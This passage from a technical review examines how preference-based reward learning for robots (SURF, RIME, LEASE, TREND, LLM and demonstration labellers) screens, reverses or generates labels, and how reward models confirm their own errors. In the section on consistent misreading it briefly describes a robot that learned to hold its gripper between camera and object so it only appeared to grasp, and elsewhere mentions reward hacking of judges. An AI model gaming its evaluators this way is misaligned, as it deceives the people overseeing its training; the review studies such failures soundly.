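SURF uses the reward model to label pairs that nobody has compared, while RIME uses the model's predictions to select which human labels to train on. When RIME reverses a human label, the new label is self-generated, because it records the segment that the model already prefers, and it replaces a human judgement about the same pair.

This weakens the main protection against self-confirmation, which is the large correction a human label produces when it contradicts a confident error. In the drawer example, the model gave such a label a probability of only 0.7%, so RIME would leave it out once the threshold had tightened.

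Combining RIME with self-labelling could even reverse a person's correct label. By the end of the round in the previous section, the reward model scored the useless sweep about 8.3 points above the steady push. If a person now prefers the push, the model gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 4,000. The program therefore reverses the label, which adds another preference for the sweep to the training data.

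In one test by Cheng and colleagues, too strict a filter did worse than no filter. They fixed the threshold at 0.5, which kept only labels that the reward model gave a probability above 61%. With 30% of the labels wrong, Walker's return was 98, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, which has no filter. An untrained reward model gives most labels a probability near 50%, so this threshold rejects most of them before the model has learned anything from them. The best of the fixed thresholds, 1.1, reached 468, and the moving threshold reached 741.

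### The warm start and the ablation

Early mistakes in choosing labels can accumulate, because the reward model trained on one round's selected labels then selects the labels for the next round. RIME tries to limit this by giving the reward model a warm start. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, RIME trains the reward model to predict the policy's bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so the model doesn't start from random weights when the first human labels arrive. RIME also keeps the network that estimates the value of actions. PEBBLE resets this network after exploration, which tends to make the robot lose some of what it learned while exploring.

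The warm start also carries a risk, because it trains the reward model to score novelty, which may have little to do with what the person wants, and the program then uses those scores to screen the person's answers. The larger allowance at the start of training reduces this risk.

Cheng and colleagues removed the parts of RIME in various combinations, with five runs of each:

| Parts in use | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button Press, 10% errors | Button Press, 30% errors |
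|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filtering and reversal | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Warm start and reversal | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and filtering | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

Filtering accounted for most of the improvement at the higher error rate. Without the warm start, filtering and reversal together scored below plain PEBBLE on Walker at a 10% error rate. This is consistent with the concern that mistakes accumulate, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

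The gain from reversal is harder to explain. Leaving out an implausible label already removes its strong push on the model, and reversing it adds a push of less than 0.001 in the other direction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reversal makes better use of the samples and makes the model's predictions more confident, an effect that Park and colleagues also credited in SURF. Adding reversal to the other two parts raised success on Button Press from 51% to 80% at the higher error rate, but the standard deviations were about 30 points.

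When the teacher makes no errors, every label that RIME leaves out or reverses was correct to begin with. RIME still scored higher than PEBBLE on Walker, Quadruped and Hammer with such a teacher, and both methods always succeeded on Button Press. The screening therefore did no visible harm on these tasks, although RIME's warm start may have hidden some of it.

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people, asking five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated one-legged hopper to do backflips. The students knew only the goal. Each student trained one robot with RIME and another with PEBBLE, using 100 labels per robot. The program mixed the clips so that the student couldn't tell which method a pair came from. The robots trained with RIME did much better and learned to do consecutive backflips.

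The students' answers disagreed with a reward written by experts nearly 40% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues call this the error rate. But who was wrong? OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the formula:

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of the backward roll, $h$ is the hopper's height, $v$ measures how strongly the joints drive the movement, and $s$ is the speed of backward sliding. No term rewards a clean landing, so a student who preferred a slower flip that ended upright to a faster one that ended in a fall could easily count as mistaken under this formula. The formula's designers spent two hours on it and described the resulting backflip as "a lot less elegant" than the one they had taught with human feedback.

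Some of the answers were probably real mistakes, since labelling took only about five minutes and early clips show a lot of flailing. Yet RIME fails when random errors occur at close to this rate. With 1,000 labels, its return on Walker was 498 when 40% of the answers were wrong and 164 when 45% were. On Cheetah, Cheng and colleagues counted the result at 40% as a failure, even with ten times as many labels. The backflip is a different task, so the comparison is loose, but success with 100 labels suggests that the students' disagreements did less damage than random reversals would have.

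*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports that human labels contradict the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets about a simulated robot hand, and treats this as exceptionally heavy noise. Random mistakes should not push disagreement above 50%, because even tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, people must have been judging by something other than the reward or consistently misreading the clips.

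People sometimes misread clips consistently. OpenAI describes a robot that learned to place its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Reversing implausible labels would not have helped, because a reward model trained on the mistaken labels would assign them high probability. The method might even reverse the correct label from the one person who noticed the trick.

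### When reversing a label helps

Suppose the model is more than 99.9% confident that segment A is better, and a person picks B. Write $e$ for the person's error rate on such pairs and $q$ for the share of them that the model ranks wrongly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that the person is right is

$$\frac{q(1-e)}{q(1-e)+(1-q)e}$$

This is below one half only when $e$ is greater than $q$. Reversing the person's label is therefore more likely than not to be correct only if the person errs more often on these pairs than the model does.

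| Person's error rate | Model's error rate | Chance that the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 30% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% |

If the model's confidence were accurate, its error rate on these pairs would be below 0.1%. The spinning arm in the study by Tien and colleagues shows how inaccurate that confidence can be.

The person's error rate on these pairs depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Cao and colleagues point out that a mistaken teacher reverses easy and hard comparisons alike, producing labels that no reward function can explain. A stochastic teacher errs mostly on close comparisons. When the true margin is 7, for example, it picks the worse segment only about once in 1,100 comparisons, so an answer that contradicts an apparently obvious ranking is good evidence that the model is wrong. The main RIME experiments used the mistaken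 teacher, which is the most favourable case for reversing labels.

Human labelers probably make more mistakes on close pairs. Li and colleagues simulated this by putting the wrong labels on pairs of segments that looked alike and that the reward model was unsure about. On Cheetah, PEBBLE then outperformed RIME at every error rate, scoring 672 to RIME's 562 at 10% and 280 to almost zero at 40%. On Walker and Quadruped, neither method had a consistent advantage. RIME probably had trouble because the reward model gives each answer a probability of about 50% on close pairs, so a wrong label looks as plausible as a right one and passes the filter.

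On Walker, Li and colleagues outperformed RIME at every error rate with a filter that did not use the reward model's predictions. They knew how many labels were wrong and that the errors fell on pairs of similar segments, so they dropped the labels on the most similar pairs. This avoids the circularity, but a designer would rarely know that much about a real person's mistakes.

### Rare cases and minority views

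The driving example from STRAPPER shows the worst case for reversal. Suppose a reward model trained on ordinary drives scores smooth drives 20 points higher than crooked ones. A person then compares a smooth drive that hits a pedestrian with a crooked one that doesn't, and picks the crooked one. If the model hasn't learned to penalise collisions, it gives this answer a probability of about two in a billion. The program then reverses the label, so the only human label involving a collision now favours the drive that hit the pedestrian.

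Tests on medical images show directly that filtering can remove rare cases. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested filters on photographs of skin lesions, with label errors that depended on the image. With 20% of the labels wrong, a filter that kept low-loss labels discarded every correct label in two rare classes early in training, and accuracy on those classes fell to zero. Overall accuracy was 73% with the filter and 80% without it. With half the labels wrong, the filter raised overall accuracy from 55% to 66%, but it still lowered accuracy on most classes other than the most common one. A method that also corrected suspect labels had the best accuracy on the most common class, but it too discarded every correct label in one rare class.

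RIME can erase a minority view in two steps. Suppose 11 of 15 people want a hopper to move forward and 4 want it to jump high, and each pair gets one label from one person. On pairs where the two goals conflict, about 27% of the labels favour height. A reward model that fits these labels gives the minority answer a probability of 27%, which is below the 38% that RIME required by the end of training on Walker, so RIME leaves those labels out. The remaining labels all favour forward movement, so the model grows more confident, and once its confidence passes 99.9%, RIME reverses the minority's answers. RIME uses the same steps to clean out random errors, and if those occurred at the same rate, the labels alone would not be enough to distinguish them from a minority view.

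Reward models may also fail to reflect disagreement among people. For language models, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted about as large a gap in reward between two answers when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's labels.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) separates noise from minority views by having everyone label the same pairs and recording who gave each answer. It estimates each person's reliability from how the answers vary together, without using the reward model. In simulated crowds, the combined labels were more accurate than a majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by up to 4 percentage points. In a simulated crowd of 150, where 110 people wanted forward movement and 40 wanted height, the method found both groups and inferred each group's labels with at least 99% accuracy. Once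 the robot had trained enough to do both, the two groups stopped disagreeing and the method no longer separated them.

Once a program can identify the groups, it can learn a separate reward for each instead of choosing between them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a system that does this for clusters of users.

Having fifteen people label every pair is expensive, but a program could request a second human label only when it would otherwise reverse the first. With error rates of 10% for people and 5% for the model, one person who contradicts the model has a 32% chance of being right. If a second person independently gives the same answer, the chance rises to 81%. The second person has to judge the clips without seeing the model's prediction, and two people can still make the same mistake, as the example of the gripper in front of the camera showed.

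## Do confidence thresholds and extra networks stop self-confirmation?

A second human judgement takes time, so most methods check self-generated labels automatically. The simplest check is a confidence threshold like SURF's. Other methods compare the answers of several networks, or a model's current answer with its earlier ones. These checks work fairly well against errors that vary, for example from one network to the next, but poorly against consistent errors, which are the kind that self-training reinforces.

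### What a threshold lets through

For 50-step segments, SURF's confidence thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999 require predicted rewards to differ by an average of only 0.09 and 0.14 points per step, respectively. Suppose two segments are equally good, but the arm moves faster in one and the reward model overrates fast movement by 0.1 points per step. Over 50 steps, this small error adds up to 5 points, which is enough for a label favoring the faster segment to pass the 0.99 threshold.

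Errors that vary at random from step to step mostly cancel out, so they are less harmful than smaller errors that are always in the same direction. If each step's error were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the margin, which combines 100 scores, would have a standard deviation of only 2. About 2% of pairs whose two members are equally good would then pass the threshold.

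### Calibration

A threshold would limit the share of wrong labels if the reward model were calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy at every level, so that predictions made with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time. Researchers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram, and the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. For example, suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% but only 80% of them are right, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 65% and 65% are right. The gaps are 15 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

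*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports such measurements for reward models on control tasks, in diagrams with ten bins. The top bin runs from 90% to 100%, so it contains every threshold Park and colleagues tried in SURF. The diagrams therefore can't show whether predictions with 99.9% confidence are right more often than predictions with 91%. They also pool all the tasks, so overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another.

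Standard training tends to produce overconfidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how the probabilities of Bradley-Terry reward models can converge to 1, and proposes an extra loss term to prevent this. Training can also improve calibration and accuracy together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model used to judge answers had 69.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 26.7%, while the best trained version had 90.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 5.2%.

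Self-training doesn't always harm calibration. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on 175,000 human preference labels, a quarter of their dataset. The model then labelled the rest. They kept the labels with at least 80% confidence, retrained the model on them and repeated the process with new labels from the retrained model. The original model was underconfident. After three rounds, the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and its score on a standard test of reward models had risen from 52.4% to 62.5%. Training on human labels for the whole dataset gave 65.8%. A larger model that started with a sixteenth of the human labels improved from 68.8% to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% when trained on all of them.

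A third model in the same study received no new human labels. Its overall score rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues note that the ordinary chat questions in this test favour long answers and the difficult ones favour short answers. A growing preference for long answers would explain the drop, and a confidence threshold does not filter out that kind of consistent error. They also warn that a model that starts with too few labels may generate poor labels and propagate the errors. Most robot reward models are closer to that situation, with a few hundred labels and no pretraining.

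### Requiring several networks to agree

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, combined a confidence threshold with a second condition, that several reward models must agree. LEASE learns from recorded behaviour, without a live robot or a teacher who answers questions during training:

1. Seven networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The program keeps the best five as a substitute for the real environment.
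2. Three reward models train on 100 human labels.
3. The policy acts in the learned environment, which produces new pairs of segments.
4. The reward models label these pairs. The program keeps a pair only if the models' average confidence exceeds 0.85 for locomotion or 0.95 for manipulation, and the standard deviation of their three probabilities is below 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the policy-learning algorithm.
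5. The reward models train on the human labels and the labels that passed. The policy trains on the new scores, and the process repeats from step 3.

The loop is more closed than SURF's, because the policy keeps producing new pairs long after the last human label.

The agreement condition can add little to the confidence threshold. For manipulation tasks, Liu and colleagues ran one of their two algorithms with a confidence threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 0.08 on the standard deviation. Three probabilities that average 0.95 have the largest standard deviation when two of them are 1 and the third is 0.85. It is then about 0.07, or 0.087 by the formula for small samples, so the limit removes almost no pairs that have already passed the threshold.

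They measured how many labels were right on three tasks with a simulated robot hand:

| Screening | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Agreement only | 85.1% |
| Confidence only | 86.0% |
| Both | 87.4% |

About 13% of the labels that passed a 0.95 confidence threshold were wrong, whereas fewer than 5% would have been wrong if the reward models were calibrated. Screening had lowered the error rate by only 2 points. (The paper's text gives improvements of 2.8% to 6.9%, which don't match its table.) This kind of screening removes labels on which the networks are unsure or disagree, so the networks were evidently confident and in agreement on most of the wrong labels.

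### The error bound and its assumption

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L \le \hat L + \eta\,\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the training loss, and $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels. The last term shrinks as the numbers of human labels $N_l$ and self-generated labels $N_u$ grow. The term $\eta\,\Omega$ accounts for wrong self-generated labels, where $\eta$ is an upper limit on the share that are wrong and $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. This term doesn't shrink as the program generates more labels.

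The need for this term follows from the loss on a single wrong label. If the model has confidence $c$ in the wrong segment, the loss on its own label is $-\log c$, while the loss on the true label would be $-\log(1-c)$. The difference is

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

which is the size of the margin. So a wrong label with 60% confidence makes the training loss look 0.4 too low, and one with 99.9% confidence makes it look 6.9 too low.

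Liu and colleagues suggest that keeping only confident pairs prevents $\Omega$ from becoming too large, but this holds only for the loss on the self-generated labels. The proof also needs a limit on the loss on the true labels, which grows with confidence. The filter reduces the number of wrong labels, but each one that remains adds more to the error. If 12.6% of the labels are wrong and each has a margin of at least 2.9, the training loss is at least 0.37 too low. For comparison, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69.

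The bound also assumes that $\eta$ describes the labels the model trains on. The paper defines $\eta$ for the reward model trained only on the human labels, before the loop begins, and the accuracy figures above also come from that model. But in every round, LEASE uses an updated reward model to label new pairs from an updated policy. The error rate can therefore differ between rounds, and the proof does not rule out an increase. In the drawer example, training on self-generated labels let more wrong labels pass the threshold, even though the pool of pairs stayed the same.

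The guarantee therefore covers only the case where few labels are wrong in a given round, so that training on them does limited harm in that round. Even this assumes that the labelled and generated pairs come from the same distribution. The proof also leaves out the filter, which removes the close pairs, and a low loss on the remaining pairs is weak evidence about the close ones. The paper's other main theorem, on the policy's performance, has no term for wrong self-generated labels.

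To test the assumption, someone would need to compare a sample of the labels that pass the filter with human judgements in every round.

### 100 labels against 2,000

Liu and colleagues tested LEASE on twelve sets of recordings, with three runs on each. People had labelled the locomotion pairs, and a scripted teacher had labelled the robot-hand pairs. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. CQL and IQL are standard algorithms for learning a policy from recordings.

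| Average score | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

These tasks can't show much about whether self-generated labels are a good substitute for human ones. The program behind the 2,000-label result, which comes from an earlier study, scored 62.8 when Liu and colleagues ran it with 100 labels, so twenty times as many human labels added only 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues also conclude that reward accuracy has little effect on performance in three of the environments. In the top row, self-generated labels seem to replace 1,900 human ones, but about two thirds of the gain in that row comes from one set of walker recordings, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18 between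 runs.

The IQL results are more informative because human labels mattered a lot on some of these recordings. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, and "medium-expert" recordings add an expert's behaviour.

| Score with IQL | 100 labels | With unscreened self-generated labels | With screened self-generated labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 78.4 |
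| Hopper, medium | 56.7 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 94.3 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 59.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 91.0 |

Unscreened labels lowered the score on three of the four datasets. Screening restored it to about its level without self-generated labels. On the two medium-expert datasets, 2,000 human labels added more than 30 points, and LEASE added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute LEASE's result to the narrow range of behaviour in expert recordings, which also limits the range of the generated pairs. I give at least as much weight to the possibility that the first 100 labels left an error that comparing the reward models' outputs couldn't reveal. The 2,000-label results come from a program with different networks, so the comparison with LEASE is not exact.

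A stricter confidence threshold didn't always help. On the medium walker recordings with CQL, raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered the score from 78.4 to 70.6, probably because fewer pairs passed and those that did were more alike. On a pen-turning task, the same change raised the score from 127.0 to 130.6.

### Networks that choose labels for one another

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) used extra networks to screen a teacher's labels. None of the labels is self-generated, but as in RIME, the reward models' predictions determine which labels to trust. Each of three reward models calculates its loss on every label in a batch and selects the 60% with the smallest loss. The first model's selection then trains the second, the second's trains the third, and the third's trains the first. A model that trained on its own selection would keep the labels that fit its mistakes. With the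 exchange, one model's mistake affects the training of another model, which may not share it.

The TREND experiments covered three Meta-world tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering), with five runs each. The scripted teacher reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers at random. The policy learned to copy one to three expert demonstrations before the first comparison and continued to train on them afterwards. With 40% of the labels wrong, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on all three tasks. The other methods, including PEBBLE and RIME with the same demonstrations, averaged about half that success rate or failed completely.

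On the button task with 40% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE failed, the exchange alone succeeded in about 40% of attempts, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. Demonstrations train the policy, not the reward models, so that increase doesn't show that the reward models became better at rejecting wrong labels.

The hammering task provides more direct evidence. When 40% of the labels were wrong, about 80% of those that Huang and colleagues used for training were correct, so out of every 100 labels, the program kept about 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. When each model selected labels for itself, the robot did worse than when the models exchanged their selections, but better than with PEBBLE.

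Random reversals are the easiest errors to remove. Huang and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which compared images of the two segments. On the drawer task, 36% of these labels were wrong, and TREND with its demonstrations still reached about 90% success. On the other two tasks, up to half were wrong, and the method struggled. When half the labels are wrong, a small loss no longer indicates that a label is correct.

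### Why several networks can share an error

The networks in TREND differ only in their starting weights and in the order in which they see the labels. The drawer example shows why that may not be enough. Suppose that in every labelled pair, the preferred segment is one unit ahead on both progress and speed. Training on such a pair raises both weights equally, so it never changes the difference between them. Three networks start from different small weights and train until their margin on the labelled pairs is 4. They then compare a segment A that is one unit ahead on progress with a segment B whose arm is 3.5 units faster:

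| Starting weights | Trained weights | Margin for A | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.2) | (2.25, 1.75) | −3.9 | 98.0% |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | (1.85, 2.15) | −5.7 | 99.7% |
| (0, 0.1) | (1.95, 2.05) | −5.2 | 99.5% |

A person would choose A, but all three networks choose B, with an average confidence of 99% and a standard deviation below 0.01. The wrong label therefore passes the LEASE filter at every setting. Under TREND, even a correct human label for this pair would have a large loss in all three networks, so none of them is likely to select it to train another.

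More generally, write the error of network $k$ on a pair as

$$e_k = b + u_k$$

where $b$ is the part that all the networks share and $u_k$ is specific to one network. Averaging many networks shrinks the contribution of $u_k$, and their disagreement measures how large it is. Neither affects $b$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of automated judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds a rate. If the reward models are unbiased, the loss in performance from using their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many models halve it. If they share a flaw, adding models doesn't remove it.

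When only unanimous labels are kept, adding networks can raise the error rate among them. Suppose each network is wrong on 10% of pairs, with half of its errors shared by every network and the rest independent. With three networks, about 5.8% of the unanimous labels are wrong, compared with 10% for a single network. With ten networks, 8.3% are wrong, because the independent errors cause more correct labels to be discarded while the shared errors all remain.

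Extra networks help most where the human labels don't constrain the scores. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a small simulated environment in which single reward networks gave very high scores to some states outside the training data, and new policies trained on those scores failed. Averaging the scores of five networks eliminated the failures. Far from the data, a network's scores depend heavily on its random starting weights, so the networks rarely overrate the same state. Different starting weights don't help much when the labels themselves make a trait such as speed look good.

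Networks that differ more in their training or inputs share fewer errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of language-model reward models were harder to exploit than single models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. The groups still failed when all their members made similar errors. Robot reward models usually have no pretraining to vary. A designer could give each network different human labels or sensor inputs, but with only 100 labels, each network would have very little to learn from.

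### Pessimistic labels

Instead of discarding doubtful labels, a program can lower the reward it assigns when the evidence is thin. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, did this for numerical rewards rather than preferences. They estimate the reward for each unlabelled state and action, then subtract a multiple of the estimate's standard error:

$$\hat R_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - z\,\Delta(s,a)$$

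Here $\Delta$ is the standard error, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the drawer example, with made-up standard errors, a familiar steady push might have an estimated reward of 8 and a standard error of 0.5, while an unfamiliar fast sweep might have an estimated reward of 13 and a standard error of 4. The pessimistic rewards are about 7.0 for the push and 5.2 for the sweep, so the policy chooses the push.

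This can catch an error that the three drawer networks shared. If progress and speed always rose together in the labelled data, a regression has little evidence to separate their effects, so the standard error is large for behaviour with much speed and no progress. The networks didn't disagree about such behaviour because their starting weights happened to be similar. But the standard error is only reliable if the regression reasonably approximates the true reward. If the regression has no input for something that matters, such as how gently the drawer closes, its error can be large even when $\Delta$ is small.

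Pessimism also penalises good behaviour that is unlike anything in the labelled data. The guarantee by Zhu and colleagues holds only if the labelled recordings cover what the best policy would do, and all the recordings, labelled and unlabelled, together cover what any policy might do.

In a simulation based on one patient's brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, 160 observations had a measured reward and 19,200 didn't. Pessimistic labels led to a total reward of −1,124, compared with −1,166 for ordinary estimates. Assigning the lowest reward to all the unlabelled data gave −1,205, slightly worse than ignoring that data (−1,198). The pessimistic method also did best in most tests with simulated walking and running robots. Part of its safety comes from using the estimated rewards to train only the policy, never the reward estimator, as PEBBLE's rescoring also does.

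### Agreement over time

A model can also check its current judgements against its earlier ones. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge which of two answers is better. The model judges each pair eight times, and each judgement counts as +1 or −1. The program adds the average of these eight judgements to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, and the program leaves out pairs whose sum is zero.

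Label accuracy rose from 80.3% to 91.5% during training. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5% over five benchmarks, up from 70.9% before training. The average was 71.7% with a plain majority vote and 72.5% when the model was trained on human labels. Leaving out the earlier labels lowered the average by 3.2 points, more than any other change. The method also gives a small reward for similar written explanations. When Liang and colleagues rewarded confident explanations instead, a smaller model's average on two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to about 65.5%.

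Averaging over rounds steadies labels that would otherwise keep flipping, but it makes a persistent error hard to undo. If every earlier label for a pair is +1 and all eight new judgements are −1, the sum is zero, so the program leaves the pair out of that round instead of reversing its label. A robot's reward model that has overrated speed since its first ten comparisons would give the same wrong answer in every round, and its consistency would count as reliability under this check.

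The language models in these experiments had an advantage because they started with mostly correct labels. They also had some human help. ConsistRM trains without human labels, but Liang and colleagues used them to choose the training pairs, removing every pair the model had judged correctly in all eight attempts.

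## Are labels from another model or from demonstrations independent evidence?

If a reward model makes the same mistake every time, checking its answers against each other won't reveal it, but a label from another source might. That source could be a language model, a recorded demonstration, or a general-purpose reward model trained on data from many robots. Its label corrects the reward model only when it is right about a pair that the reward model gets wrong, so the overlap between their errors matters as much as the source's accuracy.

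Suppose the reward model is wrong on a share $q$ of pairs, the outside labeller is wrong on a share $e$, and both are wrong on a share $b$. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is $d = (q-b)+(e-b)$, which gives

$$b = \frac{q+e-d}{2}$$

If the reward model and the outside labeller are each wrong on 20 pairs in 100 and disagree on 32, they share 4 errors, and the outside labeller correctly labels 16 of the 20 pairs that the reward model gets wrong. If they never disagree, they share all 20 errors, and the outside labels are the same as the ones the reward model would have generated. The labeller is 80% accurate in both cases. Estimating $q$ and $e$ takes some human labels, but $d$ can be measured on unlabelled pairs.

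The overlap also tends to grow during training. A reward model that learns only from one outside labeller picks up that labeller's consistent mistakes, and more labels from the same source can't correct them. ROVED keeps a second source available by combining a vision-language model with human queries.

### Language models as judges

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. A program described each ten-step segment in text, giving the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target. On a button-pressing task, the language model's answers matched the scripted teacher's on only 58.2% of pairs, and the robot performed poorly throughout training. In many early pairs, both segments showed failures and neither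 was much better than the other. For example, the arm might drift upwards in one segment and move back and to the left in the other.

Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, adds two steps:

1. The language model compares each pair twice, with the segments in opposite orders. The program discards the pair if the two answers conflict.
2. The language model then writes an imagined trajectory that starts from the same state as the better segment but does more to achieve the goal. The program checks its length and format, then stores it as preferred to the real segment.

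The imagined trajectory doesn't have to be physically possible, because the reward model scores only states and the policy never copies the trajectory.

| Labels that match the scripted teacher | Button Press | Door Open | Door Unlock | Handle Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 65.2% | 71.7% | 67.7% |
| Without the second comparison | 63.1% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Without imagined trajectories | 64.8% | 60.6% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

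The second comparison removes answers that depend on the order of the segments, but it can't remove a consistent misunderstanding. On Button Press, the program discarded 36.7% of the pairs. For every 100 pairs, it kept about 46 correct labels and 17 or 18 wrong ones, and the language model had given each wrong answer twice. Tu and colleagues point out that some of these may be close calls on which a person would also disagree with the scripted teacher.

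Imagined trajectories raised the accuracy on Button Press from 64.8% to 72.3%, although the language model didn't change. Tu and colleagues attribute this to a "positive feedback loop" in which a better reward model trains a better policy, whose behaviour produces pairs that are easier to compare. The same loop could presumably keep a robot from improving, since a policy that only fails produces only ambiguous pairs.

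With 2,000 queries per run, the robot performed about as well overall as PEBBLE did with the scripted teacher, and the language model cost about two dollars. The success rate was much lower without imagined trajectories. When the robot used only imagined trajectories, it improved quickly at first but often became unstable later.

The imagined trajectories also have the weakest safeguards in the method. The same language model produces both the trajectory and, in effect, its label, and there is no second comparison. If the model gets the task wrong, the trajectory and the label will both contain the same error. The prompt partly limits this risk, because in it the researchers explained that the gripper should first move to the object and then push it to the target. That covers most of what a person wants when the task is pressing a button, but for handing someone a cup gently, the prompt would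 also have to describe gentleness.

Judges that watch video can make the same kind of mistake as a small reward model. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a program that measured how much the image changed between frames, so it rewarded movement. In the drawer example, a judge like this would probably prefer the fast sweep to the steady push, repeating the reward model's error without having seen its scores.

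Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A judge that is given the intended task tends to report progress towards it. To counter this, they use two calls to the model. The first describes the video without being given the instruction, although it does receive a list of the objects in the scene. The second receives the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that. With GPT-6 Astra, this method outperformed seven other reward models on three benchmarks. The accuracy figures for GPT-4o-mini therefore understate what a current model can do, but a more accurate judge can still share the reward model's remaining errors.

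### Progress along a demonstration

A demonstration contains evidence that comes from a person without passing through the reward model. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* turns this evidence into preference labels by measuring how well the robot follows the stages of a demonstration in order.

A pretrained vision network converts each camera image into a vector, $o_t$ for the robot's image at time $t$ and $\tilde o_j$ for frame $j$ of a demonstration. The match between them is $e^{-\lambda\lVert o_t-\tilde o_j\rVert}$, which is 1 if the two vectors are identical; $\lambda$ sets how quickly the match falls with distance. A program then computes how much of the demonstration the robot has covered, frame by frame. At each time step, it multiplies the coverage up to the previous frame by the robot's current match to frame $j$, and keeps the highest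 value so far as the coverage up to frame $j$. The robot's progress is its coverage of every frame but the last, multiplied by its current match to the last one. If the robot matched the first two frames of a three-frame demonstration in order at 0.9 and 0.8 and now matches the last at 0.5, its progress is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If its best match to the middle frame was only 0.1, its progress is 0.045.

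A segment's score is its progress at the end minus its progress just before the start, because a robot that sits still near the goal has high progress throughout but achieves nothing. On a cube-lifting task, the success rate was 96.7% with this score and 32.0% with the sum of the raw progress values.

In the three-frame example, the robot gets the same low score of 0.045 for missing the middle frame whether it failed or reached the goal by another route that a person would find just as good. To avoid penalising good alternative routes, the system compares each segment with up to 40 demonstrations and keeps the highest score. On a task of placing a square nut on a rod, this gave a success rate of 72.0%, compared with 52.7% when the scores were averaged. A valid route that no demonstration shows still gets a low score. A robot that has to go back a step, for example to regrip the nut, may also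 get a low score because the method assumes fairly steady progress.

Labels based on demonstrations would probably correct the errors in two earlier examples. No sensible demonstration of closing a drawer shows an arm sweeping through the air, and no demonstration of feeding shows a spoon behind the person's head, so both behaviors would score low. But if the spoon approaches the mouth from the front in every demonstration, a careful approach from the side would also score low.

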